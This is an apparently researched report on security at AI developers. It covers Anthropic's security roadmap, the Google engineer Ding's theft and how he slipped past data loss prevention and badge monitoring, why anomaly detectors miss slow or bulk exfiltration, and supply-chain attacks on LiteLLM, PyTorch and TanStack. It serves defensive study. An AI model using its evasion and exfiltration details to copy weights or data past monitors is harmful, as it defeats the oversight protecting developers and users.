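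Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. But Anthropic wrote that it could not commit unilaterally and unconditionally to following them. Thezvi objects that Anthropic presents the recommendations as what safety requires, so doing less would be inadequate by its own standard. Anthropic's answer is that one developer cannot make the whole industry safe, which explains why it wants others to act too but does not make its own weights harder to steal.

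Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own roadmap. The February 2026 risk report, the first under version 3, kept targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders out of scope. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic judged that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible overall, which is a fair claim about a standard that excludes the attackers hardest to defend against.

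### The security roadmap

The roadmap's main security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. These improvements are meant to harden internal systems against attempts to compromise weights or training. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the deadline for the security goal is later.

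A second goal, due on 1 January 2027, concerns insiders more directly. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. In August 2026, its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

Anthropic has also tested what much stricter security would involve. Its candidate projects in February 2026 included a small mock research environment with isolated networks and only limited remote connections. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it moved the project's first deadline from May to September so that staff could work on the general improvements. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them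 to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security, and it did not publish the measurements. It planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon but announced no such plan for research.

Two other candidates would have addressed the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, describes one as continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. The other was a pilot in which staff would do all work with models, including research and training, through a software interface instead of handling raw weights. If that worked, far fewer researchers would be able to copy a model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the mock environment and a method for checking that a model's outputs come from the right weights. That method guards against tampering more than theft. Anthropic may be pursuing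 the other two ideas elsewhere, but neither is among the roadmap's current goals.

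## A Google engineer's theft of AI files and what monitoring missed

Court records describe one insider theft at an AI developer in unusual detail. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google discovered the copying at the end of December 2023, nineteen months after it began, and only because someone outside the company had told it about Ding's business in China.

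Ding took technical documents, and neither the charges nor the verdict mentions model weights. The case is still relevant to weight theft, because a company would rely on much the same monitoring to catch an employee who copied weights.

### What he took

Ding worked on software that lets large groups of chips run AI jobs efficiently, so he had authorised access to much of what he copied. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen material into seven categories, including the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, the systems Google builds around chips it buys from other companies, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

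The reported size of the theft grew as the case went on. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) charged the engineer with four counts and alleged that he took more than 500 files. A year later, prosecutors charged him with fourteen counts and alleged that he took more than 1,000. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reported from the trial that he had uploaded over 1,200 documents totalling more than 14,000 pages, and that prosecutors called 105 of them trade secrets.

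Experts for both sides disputed the documents' value. Prosecutors said the documents would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Both claims can be true, because a design document can save a competent team years of trial and error without being enough to build the system.

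It is also unclear how much Ding used the documents. He told investors in China that his startup, Zhisuan, could replicate Google's platform, and prosecutors argued that he uploaded more documents when investors wanted more technical detail. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

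Peter Kisang Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, consulted stolen trade secrets while working for a Chinese startup, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. He pleaded guilty in May 2022.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof and let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

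Timing seems to have mattered, because the judge asked what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Much of the evidence about the Chinese state dated from after that period. For example, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in December 2023.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

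The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese startup incubator MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to the incubator. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

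### How data loss prevention works, and how he got past it

Google ran data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data leaving a company's devices, email or network and blocks or reports it. This software generally combines several kinds of rules.

Content matching searches outgoing files for words or patterns, such as a project codename or a "confidential" label. It is cheap and easy to understand, but it depends on staff labelling documents properly. Ding's lawyers told the jury that some of the 105 documents carried no confidentiality notice and that over 160,000 employees could open many of them. Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose jobs required them.

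Fingerprinting compares outgoing files with known sensitive ones. The simplest version computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole file, but changing a single character changes the hash. Better versions compute a hash for every overlapping run of, say, eight words. If somebody copies a 50-word paragraph into a new document, that document will contain 43 of the original's runs, so the software can still recognise the passage. The software can't check a screenshot this way unless it first reads the words in the image.

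Channel rules restrict how data can leave, for instance by blocking USB drives or uploads to personal accounts. Volume rules trigger an alert when someone sends out more than a set amount of data.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed context that Google's tool relied on, such as the author's identifier and the document's original internal folder. The tool apparently depended heavily on a file's origin and much less on its contents.

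Other rules might have caught him. Many of the file names matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced chips, so a search of file names could have flagged them. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have been simpler still, but the rule would have had to check which account was in use, because personal and corporate Google Drive accounts share a web address.

A rule based on upload volume would probably not have helped. At an assumed 200 kilobytes per page, the 14,000 pages come to 2.8 gigabytes, or about 8 megabytes a day over the year of uploads. That is far below even the strictest bandwidth cap considered for Anthropic.

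### The alarm that Google closed

Google's security staff did notice when Ding, then in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. The Wire China puts the number of files at 66. Some contained information about employees, which made the staff suspect that he was leaving and might recruit colleagues.

An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was nine in the morning in California and one in the morning in Beijing. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and no plan to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

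Google already had evidence that the statement was false. It logged employees' uploads, and when investigators searched Ding's history three weeks later, they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The failure in December was therefore mostly in the investigation. Searching one person's uploads from the previous two years would have taken little effort compared with an interview.

Google's systems were also supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the same employee's account connected from another. On 4, 6 and 8 December, Ding had an intern scan his badge at his California office while he was in China. Google failed to flag the mismatch, according to The Wire China. Google also said it automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China, yet Ding uploaded files from there. Either the limits did not cover such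 uploads or Google's systems did not detect where he was.

Google suspended Ding's access to its internal pages within about an hour of the tip, around 29 December, but didn't lock his laptop until the next morning. In between, he went to the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop. The logs survived, so the deletions did not help him much. Google sent the case to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his house the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

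### Anomaly detection and the problem of false alarms

Anomaly detection needs no list of sensitive files, so it might fill some of the gaps in DLP. The software records each account's usual behavior, such as how much it uploads, when it is active and which systems it opens, and looks for departures from it. Suppose an account uploads an average of 40 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily figure varies) of 20 megabytes. A day with 140 megabytes is five standard deviations above average and raises an alarm. Many systems also compare people with colleagues who do similar work.

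Detecting theft from unusual activity is hard in machine learning research, where huge transfers, new tools and jobs started at three in the morning are all normal. Consider a researcher who moves a one-terabyte snapshot of a model on one day in ten and almost nothing on other days. Her average is 100 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 300. An alarm that triggers only above three standard deviations over her average would have a threshold of one terabyte, so she could steal the whole model in a day without exceeding it.

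A slow theft is also harder to detect if the software updates its baseline every few months, because the thief's activity gradually becomes part of the baseline. Ding's uploads went on for nearly a year.

Even a detector that handles all this will produce mostly false alarms, because thieves are rare. If a company has 2,000 accounts and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them each day, it will get 2,000 × 0.001 × 365 = 730 false alarms a year. If one employee is a thief and the detector has an 80% chance of catching him, the expected number of real alarms is 0.8, so about one alarm in 900 is real. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions, always with one thief.

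| Accounts watched | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance of catching the thief | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 730 | 1 in 900 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 73 | 1 in 150 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 80% | 73 | 1 in 90 |
| 160,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 58,400 | 1 in 73,000 |

The workload in the first row is manageable, since two alarms a day at two hours each would occupy roughly one analyst full time. The harder problem is that this analyst spends the year clearing innocent people, and in most years there is no thief to find. A plausible explanation and a signed form start to seem like enough to close a case. Ding said he wanted a record of the work he had done, and honest employees probably say the same.

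Making the detector less sensitive, as in the second row, improves the odds but misses more thieves. Reducing the number of accounts, as in the third row, improves the odds without missing more thieves, provided that only those accounts can reach the material. This is another reason to let only a few people access the weights. The last row uses the number of employees who, according to Ding's lawyers, could open many of the documents. At that scale, analysts would have to investigate 160 false alarms every day.

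A company can also require two warning signs before it raises an alarm. If each sign appears falsely on 1% of days and the two are independent, both appear falsely on 0.01% of days. But warning signs in research are rarely independent, because a researcher with a deadline works late and moves a lot of data on the same night.

Google's logs of activity on staff computers record about 3 trillion data points a day, and its software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day, according to testimony from its security staff. Prosecutors said that automated tools and human analysts regularly checked badge and login data for signs of malicious activity, but Ding still went unnoticed until December 2023.

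### What detection achieves elsewhere

The 80% catch rate in these examples is an assumption, because there is little good evidence on real catch rates. Companies seldom release logs of their staff's behaviour, and there are too few confirmed thieves to give a reliable rate. Many researchers therefore test detectors on a synthetic dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, which simulates the logins, emails and file copying of an invented company with a few malicious insiders. A good score on this dataset is encouraging but probably overstates how well the same method would work in a research cluster, where ordinary behaviour is much less regular.

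AI companies have said little about the results of their own monitoring, and OpenAI deliberately withholds the details of its detection. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records, which could help with the weakness in Google's December investigation, since software can check a suspect's past two years of uploads every time. The base-rate problem would remain, because an AI reviewer that wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts a day still produces 730 false alarms a year.

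Preventing the copying avoids some of these difficulties. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and Oxford University, proposed letting people work on frontier models only from locked-down laptops. The laptop would display a remote system and accept typing, but would have no USB port, printer or other fast way to take data out. The company would monitor users' activity and could lock a laptop remotely if it noticed suspicious activity.

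This would be a strong barrier to copying weights, because nobody can read useful quantities of them off a screen. It would have made Ding's method much harder, but someone could still photograph documents with a phone. At ten seconds a page, photographing 14,000 pages takes about 39 hours, which is tedious but possible over a year. Volkov and colleagues presented the idea in an opinion piece and left a rigorous analysis of its costs for later.

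### The case against watching staff closely

Monitoring at this depth collects a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Ding kept personal notes on his work laptop alongside the technical ones, including a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself on communicating with colleagues, and reporters at his trial could describe them. Any employee who uses a work laptop for private matters exposes that information to the security team.

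Employees who feel watched also find ways around monitoring, which can make the data unreliable. The intern who scanned Ding's badge testified that colleagues often did this for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023. The attendance rule gave employees who weren't stealing anything a reason to falsify the same badge records that Google used to detect impossible locations. A company would probably get more reliable security data if it didn't also use that data to check attendance.

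Close monitoring may also discourage researchers from speaking openly. An employee who saves documents because she thinks her employer is hiding a safety problem looks much like a thief to the monitoring software. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over suspected Signal messages, and its request that they unlock their personal phones, may make others more cautious about talking to outside experts, even about matters that are not secret. This effect is hard to measure because people don't usually report conversations they decided not to have.

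The most serious objection is that people may be suspected because of their nationality. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, under which it brought a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the cases, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. At Ding's trial, prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime. His lawyers said he had only done what is common in Silicon Valley, starting a company while still employed. They later claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected that claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

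The case gives employers little reason to treat Chinese origin as a warning sign. Ding stole trade secrets, but the judge found that none of his colleagues in China had shown any affiliation with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Singling out staff by origin would also be inaccurate. If a company with 2,000 staff singled out 500 this way and one of them was a thief, it would be wrong about the other 499, and it would pay less attention to the remaining 1,500, any of whom might sell secrets for money.

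The useful warning signs were things Ding did, such as uploading work files to a personal account and running a second company, and an employer can look for these in everyone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends personnel vetting, which can work the same way if it examines conflicts of interest and undisclosed jobs for all staff with sensitive access. Google's limits on network access from China depend on an employee's location, not birthplace. That is fairer than a rule based on origin, although it probably affects employees with family in China more often than others.

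## Malicious packages in machine learning researchers' environments

In a dependency attack, an outsider plants malicious code in a software package and waits for an employee to install it. The code then runs with that employee's permissions, which can give the attacker access similar to what Ding had when he copied documents as a Google employee. The employee who installs the package has usually done nothing suspicious, so the warning signs that pointed to Ding would not appear.

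### Why research machines are exposed

Machine learning researchers mostly write in Python and install packages from PyPI, a public index that anyone can upload to. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most packages depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically. A researcher who installs one new evaluation tool may therefore also install dozens of packages she has never heard of.

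Researchers often have reason to install a release the day it comes out, since it may be the only one that supports a new model or method. Published data don't separate researchers from other users, but PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installs of LiteLLM, a popular AI package, fetched whatever version was newest.

Research machines also hold a lot worth stealing. A researcher's laptop or cluster job may have keys to cloud storage, a token for the cluster, access to private code, and API keys for models.

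Language models in AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, an attack known as slopsquatting, as Willison noted on his blog in 2025.

Careful researchers can still install malicious code, because attackers often take over packages that people already trust. Willison summarises a survey by the programmer Filippo Valsorda of 18 such takeovers in 2024 and 2025, all of which involved a mistake on the publisher's side. Five began with phishing and about five with stolen long-lived credentials. Four exploited automated build systems that leaked credentials, three happened after a maintainer gave control to the wrong person, and one relied on an expired internet domain.

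### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Some organisations also run it as a gateway, a server that holds their API keys for those companies and forwards requests to them. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 19 March, when they compromised the tool. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, traces the break-in to a leaked token that had been replaced but not fully revoked. The incomplete revocation gave the attackers about 20 days to put malicious code behind Trivy's existing version labels.

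LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy on LiteLLM's code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses for the compromise that followed. The build system always fetched the newest Trivy instead of a fixed version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could see credentials meant for other steps. Those credentials included long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, and the malicious Trivy apparently took them.

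On 24 March the attackers used the keys to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, so many ordinary users escaped it. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. The standard installer is a Python program, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft.

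The code then searched the machine for cloud keys, cluster tokens, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It did not need another software flaw to do this. CloudSEK points out that cloud machines and cluster jobs commonly provide keys to any program running on them, so the code only had to request them. It also tried to spread through the victim's cluster.

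Strict egress controls would have stopped some of these transfers, but when an upload failed, the code created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. A list of permitted destinations that includes GitHub would have left this route open.

A bandwidth cap would not have helped at this stage, because keys are tiny. Hudson Rock (2026), another security company, later obtained a compressed archive of the stolen data that held 433,909 files in 153 gigabytes, an average of about 350 kilobytes each. Even a cap of one gigabyte a day would let out more than 2,800 files of that size. A cap would matter later, if the thief used a stolen key to reach model weights.

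### How long it lasted and whom it hit

The attack came to light partly because of a bug. The malicious code in 1.82.8 started new copies of Python, each of which ran the code again, so the copies multiplied out of control. An engineer at FutureSearch noticed the problem, and the company reported it to PyPI. LiteLLM's owner account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the maintainer's account.

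Accounts differ on how long the two versions stayed online. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, FutureSearch says 46 minutes (10:39 to 11:25), and PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. Counting from 10:39, PyPI would have received the first user report at about 11:58 and blocked the versions at about 13:11. PyPI's figure is probably the best one, because PyPI received the reports and did the blocking. LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 might be affected.

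The longer window also explains most of the gap between the download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Both rates are very roughly 800 to 1,000 a minute. Many of these downloads were automated builds, so the number of people involved was much smaller.

Many victims probably installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Most of these specified only a minimum version, which any newer release satisfies, including a malicious one. FutureSearch did not trace packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly, so the real exposure was wider.

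Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of stolen data from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK reported more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. Its pipeline count is almost identical to the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so CloudSEK may have counted files as pipelines. CloudSEK's data also covers the attacks on Trivy and on another security tool, and CloudSEK warns that finding a company in the data does not prove that the attackers breached that company.

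Some victims may never find out, because nobody can tell which organisations to warn. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked keys, highlights Hudson Rock's observation that many of the records contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner.

The best-known confirmed victim is Mercor, a startup that hires experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed the breach. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies hit through LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

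The Next Web (2026) reported that the exposed data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. AI companies were more worried that the breach might have revealed how they select data, instruct labellers and train models. A lab can lose these algorithmic secrets this way without an intruder entering its own network. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites *WIRED*. None of these accounts reports a theft of model weights.

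### The second LiteLLM attack, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers separated the stages of their build system and began replacing long-lived publishing keys with temporary ones, but another attack succeeded in October. GitGuardian, summarising the maintainers' analysis, reports no known link between the two.

On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing an administrative key for an internal service. The team deleted the file about three hours later but did not revoke the key. An attacker used the key on 10 October and obtained the GitHub token of one of the organisation's owners. From there the attacker stole tokens from two more maintainers.

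On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to override the protections on the code and build a malicious release, version 1.107.0, then used a second maintainer's token to approve it. PyPI blocked the release in under two hours.

LiteLLM's release needed a second person's approval, which the attacker supplied by holding two people's tokens. Multi-party authorization therefore protects much less when a stolen token is enough to approve a request. Anthropic requires staff who request access to weights to use a physical key, which makes this kind of attack harder, provided that approvers must use one too.

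The October attack also reached users of LiteLLM's ready-made container image, who had been safe in March because the official image pinned its components to specific versions. This time the official images included the attacker's release, and anyone who fetched the image labelled "latest" that day received it.

### PyTorch, December 2022

More than three years earlier, a similar incident affected PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building and training models. It involved the "nightly" version, a daily test build that appeals to people who want features before the official release, probably including many researchers.

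According to PyTorch, the nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project hosted on its own index. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, which did not require stealing a password or breaking into anything. The standard installer gave PyPI precedence, so Linux users who installed the nightly version between 25 and 30 December received the PyPI package instead.

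The malicious code collected system information, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped files of 100 kilobytes or more, so it would not have taken any large file of model weights. It sent the data out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. Many networks allow these lookups even when they block most other traffic.

This attack was less dangerous than LiteLLM 1.82.8 because the code ran only if a program explicitly loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch did not do by default. But it lasted more than five days, over Christmas, while the LiteLLM attack lasted a few hours. The cloud security company Wiz (2022) reported that the package's creator later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody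 could repeat the attack.

### Two employee devices at OpenAI, May 2026

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that malicious code in packages from TanStack, a popular open-source project, ran on two employees' devices. The packages came from npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. The code gained access to a small number of internal code repositories that those employees could open.

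OpenAI said the attackers extracted only "limited credential material" from the repositories. It found no evidence that they had misused it or had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them as a precaution and told Mac users to update its apps by 12 June. It also hired an outside forensics firm, but the published conclusions are OpenAI's own.

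The two devices were in OpenAI's corporate environment, and the statement does not mention its research clusters. The incident still shows how much an attacker can access through an ordinary employee's laptop. If one of the repositories had held a long-lived key to a research storage account, the attackers would probably have taken that too.

After attackers published malicious versions of the JavaScript library Axios in March, OpenAI began rolling out settings that make installers wait before accepting a new release. The rollout was still under way when the second attack came about six weeks later, and the two devices had not yet received the settings. OpenAI said the settings would have prevented the download.

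The attackers took over TanStack's legitimate release system in the middle of a build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. This limits the value of checking where a package came from, since the malicious versions came from the right place. FutureSearch argued in March that tying each release to a project's approved build process would have stopped the LiteLLM attack. It probably would have, because those attackers uploaded directly to PyPI. The same check is much weaker against an attacker who controls the build process, as in the TanStack case and LiteLLM's October attack.

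In May, attackers also uploaded a version of Mistral's own Python library that the AI company had never released, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident. Researchers often install such libraries to compare their own models with a competitor's.

### Poisoned model files and open cluster software

Model files that researchers download can also carry malicious code. Many models are shared in a format based on pickle, Python's standard way of saving data, which can include instructions that run when someone opens the file. Opening an untrusted model in this format carries the same risk as installing an untrusted package. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of them, and since early 2025 PyTorch has by default blocked arbitrary code when loading a file. Researchers who work with older models still have to convert the files or open them somewhere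 isolated.

Cluster software can let an attacker run code without a malicious package. Ray, a popular tool for spreading Python programs over many machines, was designed for trusted networks and traditionally ran jobs for anyone who could reach it. In 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting Ray clusters left open to the internet. Ray's developers disputed that this design was a flaw, because they expected users to control network access. Even on a closed network, a malicious package on one machine may be able to reach an unprotected Ray cluster on other machines.

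### Defences and their cost to a researcher

The table gives a judgement of how well each common defence would have worked against the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 and in PyTorch's nightly version. These judgements are inferred from how the two attacks worked.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyTorch nightly, December 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of exact versions, made before the attack | Blocks it | Blocks it, but nightly users want the newest build |
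| Three-day wait for new releases | Blocks it | Blocks it only until 28 December |
| Internal mirror | Blocks it if the mirror holds back new releases | Blocks it if the mirror uses PyTorch's own copy |
| Installing without credentials | Little help alone, because the code runs again whenever Python starts | Little help, because the code runs only on later use |
| Short-lived keys | Theft still possible, less time to use the keys | Theft still possible, less time to use the keys |

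**Pinned versions.** Pinning means telling the installer exactly which version of a package to use. A lock file does this for every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and records a hash of each so that the installer rejects a changed file. The hash matters because attackers can sometimes move a version label to different code, as they did with Trivy. FutureSearch found that anyone who had a lock file from before the attack and did not regenerate it that morning was safe.

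Lock files take little effort to maintain on a stable project. They help less when researchers try something new, which is what they do most, because there is no earlier version to lock to. They also preserve old bugs until somebody updates the locked versions. Each update is another chance to pick up a malicious release, so a team that regenerates its lock file every morning gets almost no protection.

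A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example. One day would have been enough to block the two LiteLLM attacks and the attack on another package, telnyx, whose malicious versions stayed online for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyTorch users would have needed a waiting period of about a week.

Cooldowns became much easier to use in 2026. Willison lists most of the main installers as supporting them by February, but pip, Python's standard installer, at first accepted only a fixed calendar date. Pip 26.1 added a rolling wait in April, a month after the LiteLLM attack. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8 in that attack, 23,142 of them through pip.

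The waiting period keeps researchers from using a new release for a few days, which is annoying when a new model runs only on the latest version of a library. It also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a tool that identifies urgent fixes and lets them through. Exemptions are easy to grant, and a researcher who gets one every week effectively has no waiting period.

If every company used a three-day cooldown, attacks might go unnoticed for three days because nobody would have installed the package. Security firms reduce this risk by scanning new uploads without waiting for users. But a PyPI user reported the March attack only after 1 hour 19 minutes, and a bug in the malware helped to reveal it, so better-written malware might well go undetected for longer than a short cooldown.

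A company can keep copies of approved packages on an internal mirror and make its machines install only from there. It can then remove PyPI from the list of permitted destinations, which closes one route out of the cluster. The mirror also gives the company a record of who installed what, so after an attack it can find out in minutes who installed the malicious package instead of searching every laptop.

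A package mirror that copies every new release immediately adds little protection, so the lab has to decide which releases to admit. As an illustration, if 500 researchers each requested one new package a week and each review took 20 minutes, reviewing would take about 167 hours a week, or roughly four full-time jobs. Even then, 20 minutes is not long enough to read most packages. A researcher who has to wait two days for approval may copy the code into her project by hand, which bypasses the mirror and leaves no record. Automatic scanning with a waiting period is cheaper than manual review and probably catches most of what a hurried reviewer would.

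A company can install packages on a machine that holds no keys, then move the finished environment to where the work happens. Malicious code that runs only during installation then finds no keys to steal. LiteLLM's maintainers adopted a version of this when they separated security scans from publishing. Installing without keys would not have been enough against LiteLLM 1.82.8, whose malicious code stayed in the installed package and ran again the next time Python started. The job that runs in the environment also needs to hold as few keys as possible and be unable to send data to arbitrary addresses. Sandboxes for code written by AI agents rely on the same two limits.

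Researchers often install a package in the middle of an experiment to see whether it helps. If they have to build a new environment each time, a ten-second step may take ten minutes. Companies can reduce the delay by offering an unrestricted setting with public data and no keys, and a strict one for work with unreleased weights. This becomes a problem when an idea that worked in the unrestricted setting needs to run on the unreleased model, because its packages must then be brought into the strict setting.

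**Short-lived keys.** A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an archive months later. According to CloudSEK, the FBI warned in July 2026 that people linked to the March attackers were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the break-ins. An expired key also doesn't need to be revoked, a step that LiteLLM's team missed in May.

Short-lived keys don't stop malware that acts immediately, as the March code did when it tried to spread through clusters. They are also awkward for long jobs. A two-week training run with hourly keys needs 336 renewals, and the run may stop if one fails overnight. Software can renew keys automatically, but the job then holds a credential for getting new ones, which malware inside the job can use for as long as the job runs. The company can limit the damage by giving each key access only to the storage the job needs, though somebody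 must then work out which storage that is before every experiment.

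## Unreleased models behind chat and API endpoints: xAI's leaked keys and Claude Mythos Preview

Some of the keys that malware collects from research machines are for calling models, and anyone who finds one may be able to use an unreleased model without breaking into the company's storage. Such keys from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appeared on GitHub twice in 2025. In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks after one of them reached it through a contractor's access.

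### How staff get to use an unreleased model

Companies commonly give staff an internal chat page that works like a public chatbot but requires a company login. Programs access the models through an API, using a key. Coding tools call the same API from an engineer's laptop, so they keep a key or token there. Contractors and outside evaluators get test accounts, which they often use on computers that the AI company doesn't manage.

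| Route | Typical users | Proof of identity | Likely leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat page | Any employee | Company login | Stolen login token |
| API | Researchers, automated jobs | Key stored in a program or settings file | Published code, malicious packages |
| Coding tool | Engineers, AI agents | Key or token on the machine | Malware, copied settings files |
| Test account | Contractors, evaluators | Login or key issued through another firm | Shared logins, accounts that outlast the contract |

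All of these routes lead to the same servers. A request names a model and contains some text. A gateway checks the key and passes the request to a machine that has the weights in memory, and that machine sends text back. The user never receives the weights, so a company that goes from 100 users to 1,000 issues 900 more credentials without handing out any copies of the model. Heavy use may require more servers, each with the weights loaded, but the company can keep these in the same protected cluster.

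The gateway has to check that the key is valid and that its holder may use the requested model. If it skips the second check, anyone with a valid key can use any model whose name they know or can guess.

### The xAI keys

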